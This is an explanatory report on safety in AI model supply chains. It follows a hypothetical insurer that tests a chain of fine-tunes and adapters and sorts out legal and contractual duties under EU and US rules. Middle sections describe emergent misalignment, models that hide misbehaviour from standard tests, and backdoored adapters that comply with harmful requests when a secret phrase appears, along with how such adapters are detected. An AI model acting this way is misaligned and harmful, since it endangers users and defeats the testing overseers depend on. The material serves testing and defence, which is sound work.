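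Han and Takahashi acknowledge that their sample isn't random. They started from about 2,700 derivatives of four base models, favoured those with informative model cards, and deliberately included some unsafe variants, such as models whose makers had removed the refusals. Integrators therefore can't use the figures to estimate what share of public fine-tunes is unsafe. The figures do suggest that the typical loss is small and that a few models lose a great deal, so integrators have good reason to test the particular fine-tune they plan to use.

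### When narrow training spreads

Weaker refusals matter only when someone asks for something harmful, but in *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow task leads a model to give harmful answers to innocent questions unrelated to that task. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The resulting model recommended violence, for example, to users who wanted money quickly.

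Published results on emergent misalignment vary widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained narrowly on medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts, respectively. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempted replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open-weight models.

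Part of the disagreement comes from differences in training and scoring, and Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to remove these. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets chosen to produce the effect, and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour they calculated

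$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer shows it. The averages ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Neither extreme is easy to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on ordinary capability tests, so some of its bad answers may be mere incompetence. In Qwen3.8, the adapters modified the attention parts of only 16 of the 64 layers, which may explain why so little happened. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much another run would differ.

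Their results show that short tests can miss changes in a model's behaviour. Most earlier studies used a handful of open questions, often the same eight. The models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to those eight questions, yet their discrimination score had shifted by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical results on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Domingues and colleagues also cite Dubiński and colleagues, who found that some remedies only hide the problem, so the model passes standard tests but misbehaves in particular contexts. The insurer should therefore test with its real standing instructions and plan documents in the prompt, not only with bare questions.

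Twelve of the 13 datasets had a control version with the same prompts but good answers, and training on these controls produced almost no shift. Honest billing examples are therefore unlikely to make B's model hostile to members. However, B's data also contain answers that were right for the plans they came from but are wrong for this insurer, and none of these experiments covers that case. The base model has some influence too. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could be used to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

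A trait can even pass from one model to another through data in which no reader would find it. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning* in 2025. They took a "teacher" model with some trait, such as naming the owl as its favourite animal, and had it generate lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers began to favour owls as well. This worked when teacher and student shared a base model and generally failed when they didn't. If B used another fine-tune of lab A's model to write practice billing questions, an odd trait of that model could reach B's product even if B's staff read every question. B should record which model generated its training data, just as it records the parent model.

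### Why an adapter belongs to one base

Adapters raise the same problems and add one of their own, because they can come loose from the model they were made for. In the notation of most papers, with B and A for the two thin matrices, the LoRA formula is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where r is the rank and α is a constant that the developer chooses.

Training fits the adapter's correction, Δ = (α/r)BA, to one particular W. If lab A releases a new base model in which the matrix is W + D, loading the old adapter changes the matrix to W + D + Δ. The insurer has tested W + Δ and lab A has tested W + D, but nobody has tested W + D + Δ.

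This would matter less if effects simply added up. In a single layer, the adapter still contributes Δx for any given input x. But a language model has dozens of layers, each layer's input comes from the layers before it, and those have changed as well. The adapter now receives inputs that it never met in training, and later layers don't respond to its output in proportion. Let f stand for any test result, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The part that separate tests can't predict is

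$$I = f(W + D + \Delta) - f(W + D) - f(W + \Delta) + f(W)$$

Existing tests give the last three terms, but the insurer has to run the combined model to find the first.

The same formula describes two adapters in one model if D stands for the second adapter's correction instead of a new base. Two adapters that each pass a test alone can fail it together, even if I is zero. Suppose the insurer requires the assistant to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests. The model refuses 99% without adapters, and each adapter lowers that rate by 3 points. The model passes with either adapter alone, at 96%, but fails with both, at 93%.

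*Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) gives figures for mathematics and programming, though not for safety. Merging four public adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 10.5 points, from 70.7% to 60.3%. On their own, the maths adapter lowered the score by 4.7 points, the general language adapter lowered it by 5.3 and the medical adapter raised it by 1.6, while the paper calls the code adapter neutral. These changes add up to a loss of 8.4 points, so most of the drop looks like the sum of the adapters' separate effects. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the interaction between adapters may be zero. Halving every correction before merging brought the score back to 70.5%. The maths adapter made the model worse at these maths problems, so adapters need testing even when their names suggest what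 they do.

The way the software combines adapters matters too. The correct method multiplies each pair of matrices and then adds the products. If a developer adds the matrices first and multiplies afterwards, the result is

$$(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1$$

and the last two terms are corrections that nobody trained. Paramkusham made a mistake of this kind in an early version of the study, when merging a safety adapter into each fine-tune. The faulty merge, which also weakened the safety adapter and left part of it out, raised the share of harmful requests that the two safety-trained models answered by 9.1 percentage points on average. With the correct merge the increase was 1.3 points. The adapter files were the same in both cases.

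Mismatched adapters seem to be common. Aharon and colleagues checked a random sample of 80 public adapters to see whether the declared base model matched and whether the correction was large enough to have any effect. Only 7.5% passed. One adapter's page described it as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file recorded that it was trained on Llama 3. Replacing it with a sound adapter reduced the loss on GSM8K from 21.7 points to 9.2. The 7.5% figure is probably too low, because the check compares names and would fail an exact copy of the right base under another name. It would also pass new weights under an old name, which is a worse error because only the hash in the insurer's inventory would reveal it.

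An organisation with many adapters can't test every combination. Fourteen adapters make 91 pairs, and a thousand make almost half a million. It is more practical to list the combinations that have passed testing and configure the servers to refuse all others. The organisation should keep the original adapter files even if it merges them for speed, because merging makes it harder to trace a behaviour to an adapter's supplier, as *Compress then Merge* (2026) acknowledges.

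### Adapters that someone has tampered with

The problems described so far were unintended, but someone can also put a backdoor in an adapter deliberately. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase in the input switches on. Until the phrase appears, the adapter works normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to find the backdoor. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built tampered adapters that still solved maths problems as advertised. When the phrase was present, the three models they tested complied with 74% to 78% of harmful requests on average.

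Studies of detection report very different results. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 numbers describing the shape of its correction, and trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 tampered examples. For each of three model families, the classifier correctly sorted 50 new clean adapters and 50 new tampered ones. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of how the weights had changed, and it detected none of 48 tampered adapters.

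The difference comes mostly from the information each detector had. The classifier was trained on tampered adapters with the same two kinds of trigger that were used in the test. Bulut's reviewer had no tampered examples to learn from, which is closer to the insurer's position. The reviewer did better on full fine-tunes of the same small model, where it caught 40 of 47 tampered ones and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. It also did far better on adapters when it was given a list of the words that the change had made more likely. A script produced this list by running the original and the changed model on six ordinary tasks. With the list, the reviewer caught 41 of the 48 tampered adapters, although none of the tasks contained the secret phrase.

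Neither study tested an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to evade it. The false alarm rate, seven in 320 or 2.2%, is also a problem. If one update in a thousand is tampered with, a team that checks a thousand updates should expect about 22 false alarms and perhaps one real detection. An alarm isn't proof of tampering, but it justifies a closer look and possibly a call to the supplier.

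Repairing a tampered adapter makes little sense if a clean one is available. The method Huo and colleagues propose cut the attack success rate to between 39% and 50%, and the three other repairs they tried barely changed it. The insurer trained its own adapter, so it is more exposed through B's fine-tune than through the adapter. It can check B's signature and then compare the outputs of B's model with those of lab A's on a few ordinary tasks, which takes little effort.

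### A test plan for the insurer's assistant

The insurer can run the same cases through three versions of its main model: lab A's base, the base with B's fine-tune, and the base with both the fine-tune and the insurer's adapter. It should start from the exact base that B used, because an earlier version without instruction training may refuse almost nothing. It keeps the standing instructions, plan documents and text-generation settings the same across all three, so that only the weights differ.

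Claims staff write the approval and cost questions and take the answers from the plan documents. The harmful requests come partly from public test sets and partly from the insurer's own business, such as requests to forge a doctor's letter or look up a neighbour's claims. The test plan also needs sensitive questions that the assistant *should* answer, such as whether the insurance covers treatment after an overdose, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests. It also includes questions unrelated to insurance, which the insurer scores separately for deception, discrimination and the like. The results might look like this (all figures are invented).

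| Cases | Base | Base + fine-tune | Base + fine-tune + adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval questions answered correctly | 52% | 71% | 93% |
| Of these, approval for scans | 48% | 9% | 64% |
| Deductibles and co-payments calculated correctly | 81% | 84% | 83% |
| Harmful requests refused | 97% | 91% | 90% |
| Sensitive but harmless questions answered | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Unrelated questions answered acceptably | 98% | 98% | 97% |

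Managers who saw only the 93% in the top row would miss the error that cost the member $1,900. The base model does no better than chance on scans. Training on B's billing examples made the fine-tune nearly always wrong on scans, and the insurer's adapter only partly corrects this. If the insurer had tested only the final model, it would have seen the 64% and probably trained its adapter on more scan examples. With results for all three versions, it can also ask B to correct the fine-tune's training data.

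The weaker refusals appeared with B's fine-tune, so the insurer should raise them with B. The excessive caution appeared with the insurer's own adapter, which it should retrain. The drop from 91% to 90% may be chance, and the insurer needs a statistical comparison before acting on it. The table also doesn't prove what caused any particular wrong answer.

Scoring needs as much care as the test cases. In the first version of Paramkusham's study, Llama 3.2 1B appeared to answer 70% of harmful requests after legal training, but the correct figure was 10%. The scoring program missed refusals because it searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the model's answers often used curly ones. Somebody at the insurer should read perhaps a hundred answers in each category and check that the automatic scores agree.

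The insurer must also test the exact adapter file it will release, not just another one trained the same way. Paramkusham trained Gemma-2 2B three times on the same mix of financial and safety data, changing only the random seed, and the three models answered 2%, 15% and 69.5% of harmful requests. When the insurer retrains its adapter, even on the same data, earlier test results no longer apply.

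These tests are not very expensive. Five sets of 400 cases (the scan questions are part of the first) require 2,000 answers from each of the three versions of the model, or 6,000 in all. The first two columns stay valid as long as B and lab A change nothing, so testing a new adapter takes only 2,000 more answers. A new base model changes all three columns, and the insurer would need a fine-tune and an adapter made for it.

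### Repair or plain retesting

Several groups offer methods that restore a fine-tune's refusals without retraining it from scratch, and SafeGene is one of the more successful. Wang, Kou and colleagues first weaken a copy of a safe model, then train an adapter that makes the copy safe again. They keep the layers that react most strongly to harmful requests and add these to the fine-tune, adjusting one number per layer to set the strength. Average attack success fell from 39.91% to 28.44%, below its level before fine-tuning, while accuracy on the four tasks stayed at about 90%. Attack success on Llama-3-8B fell by only 4.4 points. The tests covered only single text messages, and the researchers leave users to check whether the repaired models refuse too many harmless requests.

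Han and Takahashi extract a safety patch once from the instruction-trained base and then add it to any of its fine-tunes. In their tests, the patch raised the Llama group's safety score by about 8.5 points with little change in refusals of harmless requests or in general ability. On the Qwen models, the safety gains more often came with more refusals of harmless requests or weaker general ability.

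Repairs can also make a model less safe. Wu and colleagues tested an existing method called RESTA, which adds a fixed safety correction to the weights. It cut the unsafe rate of the code model from 80.2% to 2.0% but raised that of the medical model from 8.3% to 23.3%, so an insurer could not assume from the first result that RESTA would make the medical model safer. Paramkusham trained a "safety adapter" on a well-known set of preferred answers. Used on its own, the adapter raised the share of harmful requests that Gemma-2 2B answered from 1.5% to 24.5%. Most of the preferred answers in that set are helpful replies rather than refusals, so the adapter probably taught the model to comply. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks at another.

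Repairing the model wouldn't save the insurer money on testing, because a repair changes the weights again and it would have to rerun its whole test plan. The insurer can instead stay on version 4 of B's fine-tune and ask B, its supplier, to mix refusal examples into the training data for the next version. A repair method is more useful to someone who depends on a public fine-tune whose maker no longer answers messages, provided they test the repaired model as if it were new.

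## Dividing duties between model suppliers, modifiers and application builders

In testing, the insurer traced most of the wrong scan answers to vendor B's billing data, but B only has to correct that data if a law or contract requires it. The insurer should check whether one does before release, while it can still choose another supplier. It should start with regulation, which imposes some duties that the parties can't waive. Contracts have to cover the remaining duties, which are nearly all of them for most model components.

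The hypothetical insurer is American. Suppose it also sells health plans in Ireland, so that EU law applies to its assistant there.

### What a model's provider must tell builders

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and another for *AI systems*, the applications people use. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, points out that the model and the system can have different providers, and that both providers have duties. Lab A is the provider of its base model because it developed the model and put it on the EU market under its own name. The insurer is the provider of the assistant for the same reason.

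Since August 2025, a model provider has had to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that intend to build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The information for builders must let them understand what the model can and can't do, and must cover a minimum set of items, including the intended tasks, the architecture, the input and output formats, the licence and the type and origin of the training data. The provider's evaluation results belong in the documentation for the authorities, so a builder can't count on seeing them.

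The provider must keep all this up to date for as long as the model is in use. The European Commission (2025) reads the Act as treating everything a provider trains from the same large pretraining run as one model. Provider D could therefore change its weights five times without legally creating a new model, but it would still have to revise the documentation.

Lab A may owe builders none of this information. The Act exempts a provider from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use. The exemption doesn't cover models with *systemic risk*, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this category. The Commission also interprets "free and open-source" strictly, so a licence doesn't qualify if it requires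 a separate agreement above a certain number of users or payment above a certain scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence requires a separate agreement for large service companies, so it probably wouldn't qualify. Moonshot would then owe builders more information than the developer of a model licensed without such conditions.

A foreign lab can also exclude the EU from its licence. If the exclusion is clear and a company still builds the model into a system for the EU market, the Commission considers that company the model's provider, however little it changed the model. Integrators should therefore check the licence for such an exclusion first.

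### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act leaves open at what point a company that alters someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, supply a test. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission uses computing power:

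$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at about six operations per parameter (weight) for each token, a word or piece of a word. Two are for running the model forwards and four for working out the corrections. If B trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of billing questions, it would use about

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{8} = 4.2 \times 10^{19}$$

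operations. If lab A used 3 × 10²⁴ for the base, the threshold is 10²⁴, and B is some 24,000 times below it. B would need about 2.4 trillion tokens to reach it. The number of parameters cancels out when the same model is on both sides, so for an ordinary fine-tune the criterion amounts to training on a third as much data as the original developer used.

Some companies do train that much. Cursor reportedly said that the base model supplied a quarter of Composer 2's total compute. If so, the modification used three times the base model's compute, or nine times the threshold. A company in this position would become a provider if it entered the EU market and its model still counted as general-purpose.

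Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took to train. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. For other models, it is a third of 10²³, the level at which the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose.

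| What B knows about the base | Threshold | How far below it B is |
|---|---|---|
| It took 3 × 10²⁴ operations | 1 × 10²⁴ | 24,000 times |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 800 times |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 79,000 times |

B does not become a provider in any row, but the second threshold is one-thirtieth of the first for the same model. A company that used 10²³ operations to modify lab A's base would be a provider only if it didn't know how many operations were used to train the base. Companies that modify models heavily therefore have good reason to ask for that figure.

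A modifier that crosses the threshold has mostly light duties. It must document its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. It must also appoint a representative in the EU if it is based outside the EU. But if the base model had systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full set of duties for such models and must notify the Commission within two weeks.

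When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an API, it can be unclear who modified the model. The Commission would decide case by case and regards control over the weights as an important factor, which points to the host as the modifier.

### Whether compute tracks behaviour

The Commission chose its criterion partly because it expects a model trained that much further to differ enough that authorities and builders will need new documentation. So much training also usually involves a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. For models with systemic risk, the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification. The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model, so modifiers of large models would reach a fixed threshold with less data. The Commission concedes that few modifications meet the criterion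 today and calls it primarily forward-looking.

All this is reasonable for large modifications, but small ones can change behaviour too. Even a small, harmless fine-tune can weaken a model's refusals, and storing the weights at lower precision can change behaviour with no further training.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, looked for something better. They propose measuring the change in behaviour directly, with compute and similar quantities as cheaper stand-ins once experiments have shown how well these predict it. One direct method scores both models on several broad capabilities and adds up the absolute differences. Another compares their answers question by question, using a measure called CAPA:

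$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is how often the two models agree and c_exp is how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose versions 4 and 5 of B's fine-tune each answer 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no approval questions correctly, so their capability scores are the same. If version 5 corrected 150 old errors and made 150 new ones, the versions agree on only 70% of the questions. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so κ is about 0.29, which is low for two versions of one product.

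Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability scores for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, because question-by-question results depend too much on which questions are asked. They acknowledge that a model may keep its capabilities while its propensities, and therefore its risk, change, but they leave that problem to later work. They also set no numerical threshold, since they consider that a policy choice.

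The compute criterion is probably the right one for deciding who has to file documentation. Modifiers can calculate it in an afternoon, whereas a behavioural test strict enough to catch every weakened refusal would turn thousands of hobbyists into regulated providers. But it doesn't measure whether a fine-tune is safe. The European Commission's guidelines leave some room for judgment, since they call the criterion "indicative" and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. The Commission's *General FAQ* is more categorical and says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they pass the one-third compute threshold. Someone who used little compute to strip the safeguards from a very capable model could therefore cite the FAQ to argue that they are not a provider, while the Commission could cite its guidelines to argue that they are.

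### When an integrator takes on a high-risk system

The Act's heaviest duties, such as risk management and a formal conformity assessment, fall on providers of high-risk AI systems. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It probably doesn't cover an assistant that explains plan rules, but it would if the insurer also had the assistant estimate members' health risks for setting premiums.

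Under Article 25, a company that did not build a system becomes its provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a *substantial modification* to one that remains high-risk afterwards, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, identifies general-purpose and agentic systems as hard cases because their intended purpose is often difficult to determine.

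Our insurer built its assistant, so it is already the provider and would take on the high-risk duties directly. Article 25 would matter if the insurer had instead bought a finished chatbot from provider D and then used it to set premiums. The insurer would then replace D as the provider of that system, even if it had not changed any weights and regardless of how much compute it had used.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The insurer could therefore keep its regular adapter retraining from counting as one by describing it in that assessment, along with the tests each new adapter must pass. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, so the plan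 would have to rely on testing each new adapter.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

These high-risk rules, including Article 25, don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments adopted on 8 July, moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include insurance pricing. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendments are in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

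A system put on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply to it stays outside them until its design changes significantly. The text is unclear on whether replacing the base model counts as such a change, so an integrator would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

The Omnibus also rewrote two paragraphs on supply chain cooperation. The legal alert *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that these changes first appeared in the final compromise and were not in any institution's negotiating position.

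The first change concerns the original provider of a system that someone else has turned into a high-risk one. The original provider already had to cooperate with the new one. The text now specifies that, where relevant, this includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The list is useful but leaves a large gap, because a provider owes none of this if it has clearly stated that its system is not to become high-risk. Providers can easily add such a sentence to their standard terms.

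The second concerns component suppliers. A provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a part of it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of parts, so B's fine-tune and C's classifier are now clearly covered. It also made breaches of both paragraphs punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

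Free and open-source components are exempt from the written agreement, except general-purpose models. Elsewhere, the Act doesn't require Lab A to inform builders when it publishes an open-source model, but this exception may require it to have a written agreement with any builder who uses the model in a high-risk system, including people it has never heard of. A licence file might serve as the agreement, or perhaps only B, as the insurer's direct supplier, has to sign. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on Article 25 and should settle this before December 2027.

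### The American rules

The United States has no comparable general law, so for now the relevant duties come from the states. Congress had stalled on federal AI regulation by June 2026, when *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported on the states' efforts. That month, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) described one of several competing bills.

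California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this total includes computation used for later fine-tuning and modifications. On a literal reading, even a tiny fine-tune of a model above that threshold is a frontier model, though it is less clear that its maker becomes a frontier developer. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

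A less well-known Californian law is more likely to apply to a company like vendor B. It requires developers to post documentation about training data whenever they make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, publicly available to Californians, according to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

Colorado comes closest to dividing duties along the chain, but its law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It replaces a broader 2024 act that the state dropped before it took effect, after a lawsuit by xAI and opposition from the federal government (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the same date for the new law "unless delayed" by xAI's challenge.

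The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those on insurance claims. A component maker counts as a developer if it intended the component for such a tool, unless someone built it in without the maker's knowledge. A modifier that deliberately changes a tool's intended use so that the tool falls under the law becomes a developer, and the earlier developer no longer counts as one. Developers must tell the companies using their tools about known limitations and, within a reasonable time, about material updates. Developers and these companies must keep records for three years, which may include version identifiers and changelogs.

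| Rule | In force | What brings a modifier under it | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model rules | Since August 2025 | More than a third of the original compute | Document the modification |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Total compute above 10²⁶, including later training | Publish safety frameworks and reports |
| California training-data law | Since January 2026 | Releasing a substantial modification to the public | Publish documentation of the training data |
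| Colorado SB 26-189 | From January 2027 | Changing the intended use to an important decision | Inform the companies that use the tool |

Colorado's test seems the most sensible for ordinary applications, because a change of use creates more risk for a patient or borrower than a change in compute. But it would not cover the insurer's problem, since B's scan error came from training that did not change the intended use.

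The insurer's assistant may also fall outside the law. The Colorado General Assembly excluded tools that answer consumers' questions, provided nobody intends them for important decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. The law firm ZwillGen expects this exclusion to cover most general-purpose chatbots. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* adds that organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are generally exempt from the disclosure and consumer-rights provisions. HIPAA normally covers health insurers.

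### Writing the rest into contracts

None of the Californian laws entitles the insurer to notice of a change to C's classifier. The insurer needs a contract that requires such notice, and the supplier's standard terms may not require it.

**Notice of changes.** A clause requiring notice of changes needs a clear definition of a change. Colorado's definition of a material update is a good start, because it includes model parameters, default settings and documentation as well as software. But it applies only if the developer knows, or should know, that the update is likely to matter for the intended use. C can't know how many of the insurer's members ask about treatment after an overdose, so it may not recognize which updates matter to them. The insurer should ask C to announce every change to the weights, the blocking threshold or the list of forbidden topics, and decide for itself which ones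 matter. C will reasonably want an exception for urgent security fixes, which it could make at once and report within a day.

**Version lifetimes.** The insurer can work out how long it needs an old version to remain available. Suppose it takes two weeks to test a new version of B's fine-tune, four to retrain and test the adapter, and two to release the result gradually. If the first adapter fails, retraining and retesting add six weeks, for a total of 14. Thirty days' notice of version 4's withdrawal would be too short, while 120 days would leave a small margin. The insurer holds a copy of B's weights, so from B it mainly needs a licence to keep using the old version and a promise of continued support. Provider D has to keep the old model running and may charge for the cost.

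**Test access.** The insurer needs access to both versions during the overlap so that it can send them the same questions. The Omnibus's list (documentation, known failure modes and access for testing) would make a decent contract clause even for systems that are not high-risk. The contract should also allow the insurer to share its results with other suppliers. Otherwise, B and C could each blame the other, and nobody could show them both the same evidence.

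When a member complains, C and D should be able to identify the version that handled her request and preserve their records of it. The contract needs a named contact, a deadline for a first reply and permission to share the findings with the regulator. Without that permission, a confidentiality clause could stop the insurer from giving the explanation it owes.

An **indemnity** is a promise to cover someone else's losses from certain claims. AI suppliers that offer one commonly limit it to claims that the model or its output infringes copyright or other intellectual property, so it would not cover a $1,900 bill caused by a wrong answer. They also commonly exclude claims that arise from the customer modifying the product or combining it with other products. The insurer deliberately does both with B's fine-tune, so a broadly worded exclusion would leave it with no protection.

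A narrower exclusion would apply only *to the extent that* the customer's modification caused the loss. Tests before release can then settle many disputes. In the insurer's own tests, B's fine-tune did better on scans with the adapter than without it, so B could hardly argue that the adapter caused the error.

The insurer should also compare any cap on the indemnity with the likely loss. If B's liability is capped at one year's fees of $60,000 and 200 members each owe $1,900, B covers at most $60,000 of the $380,000 loss. A small vendor may not be able to pay more than that, even if its contract requires it to. In that case, insurance cover for B is worth more than a higher cap.

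Colorado's new law will void contract clauses, including indemnities, that protect a party from liability for its own acts or omissions that breach the state's anti-discrimination law, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. A vendor therefore couldn't make the insurer pay for the vendor's own discrimination.

Lab A signs no contract with anyone. Its only terms are those of the open-weight licence that comes with the download, and the common ones include no warranty of quality. The MIT licence provides the software "as is", "without warranty of any kind", and disclaims liability for damages. The Apache 2.0 licence has a similar disclaimer, but it allows B to sell its customers a warranty or an indemnity, provided B does so only on its own behalf and protects the original developers from any resulting claims. B must also mark the files it has changed. The insurer can't get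 a warranty from lab A, but such a licence doesn't prevent it from getting one from B that covers the entire fine-tune, including whatever B inherited.

### What an economic model predicts

Bargaining over such terms depends partly on who profits from a better model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies this with a game-theoretic model of one AI model provider and two competing firms. Each firm pays the provider to fine-tune the provider's model on the firm's own data, pays again for every use, and sells the resulting product to consumers. The analysis concerns *consumer surplus*, the value consumers get beyond what they pay, and does not address liability.

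Forcing down retail prices in an AI supply chain can hurt consumers, though it usually helps them in an ordinary one, because firms with thinner margins buy less fine-tuning and the product gets worse. Qian and colleagues find that policies promoting price competition help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while subsidies for computing help only when these costs are low. Policies that promote competition on quality, such as a ban on misleading claims about what a product can do, always help.

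Those quality policies also raise the provider's profits and lower the downstream firms' profits. If disclosure duties work the same way, which is an extrapolation from the model, integrators would have a commercial reason to resist rules that benefit their customers. Price competition and subsidies can sometimes leave everyone better off. As computing gets cheaper, price policies may stop working and subsidies may start working.

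These results describe a hypothetical market. The insurer's own chain does not fit several of the model's assumptions, since lab A gives its weights away and B trains them on its own machines. The model also does not estimate how often products cause harm. It does indicate that a firm with less to gain from fine-tuning will spend less on doing it well, a drawback that advocates of downstream duties tend to overlook.

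### Who does what for the insurer's assistant

The insurer might divide the work in its American business this way. "Contract" means the duty exists only if the insurer negotiates it.

| Duty | Who performs it | What obliges them |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the base model's uses and limits | Lab A | Usually nothing, for an open-source release |
| Name the fine-tune's parent and correct its billing data | Vendor B | Contract |
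| Answer for defects that the fine-tune inherited | Vendor B | Contract |
| Retrain the adapter and test it with each new fine-tune | Insurer | Its own release rules |
| Test the whole assistant before release | Insurer, with test access from B, C and D | Its own release rules; contract for the access |
| Announce classifier changes and keep the old version during testing | Vendor C | Contract |
| Keep a dated version of the backup model running | Provider D | Contract |
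| Switch the assistant off | A named manager at the insurer | Its own release rules |
| Identify the version behind a disputed answer | Insurer for the main model; C and D for theirs | Its own logging rules; contract |
| Explain the error to the member and put it right | Insurer | The member's policy and insurance regulation |

B is more likely to refuse the third row than any other, since it didn't train the base model and can't inspect lab A's data. But B chose the base model and charges for the result, and it can test the fine-tune for billing errors before selling it. If B still refuses, the insurer should price the fine-tune as a component with no warranty and set aside money for the extra testing.

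## Deciding whether to accept a new model version

Vendor B releases version 6 of its fine-tune and tells customers that it answers billing questions better than version 5. Even if this is true, the insurer may be worse off with version 6, because B measured average performance on its own questions. Before switching, the insurer needs to know which answers get worse and to have a way to switch back.

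### What to pin

*Pinning* a component means fixing the exact version that the software uses until somebody deliberately changes it. The insurer pins B's fine-tune by its hash and provider D's hosted model by its snapshot name. But the answer also depends on the standing instructions, the adapter, the classifier and its blocking threshold, the text-generation settings and any tools the model can call, such as a claims lookup. The insurer has to pin all of these in the release record. If one of them changes between the old test and the new one, the insurer can't tell whether the model caused a difference in the results.

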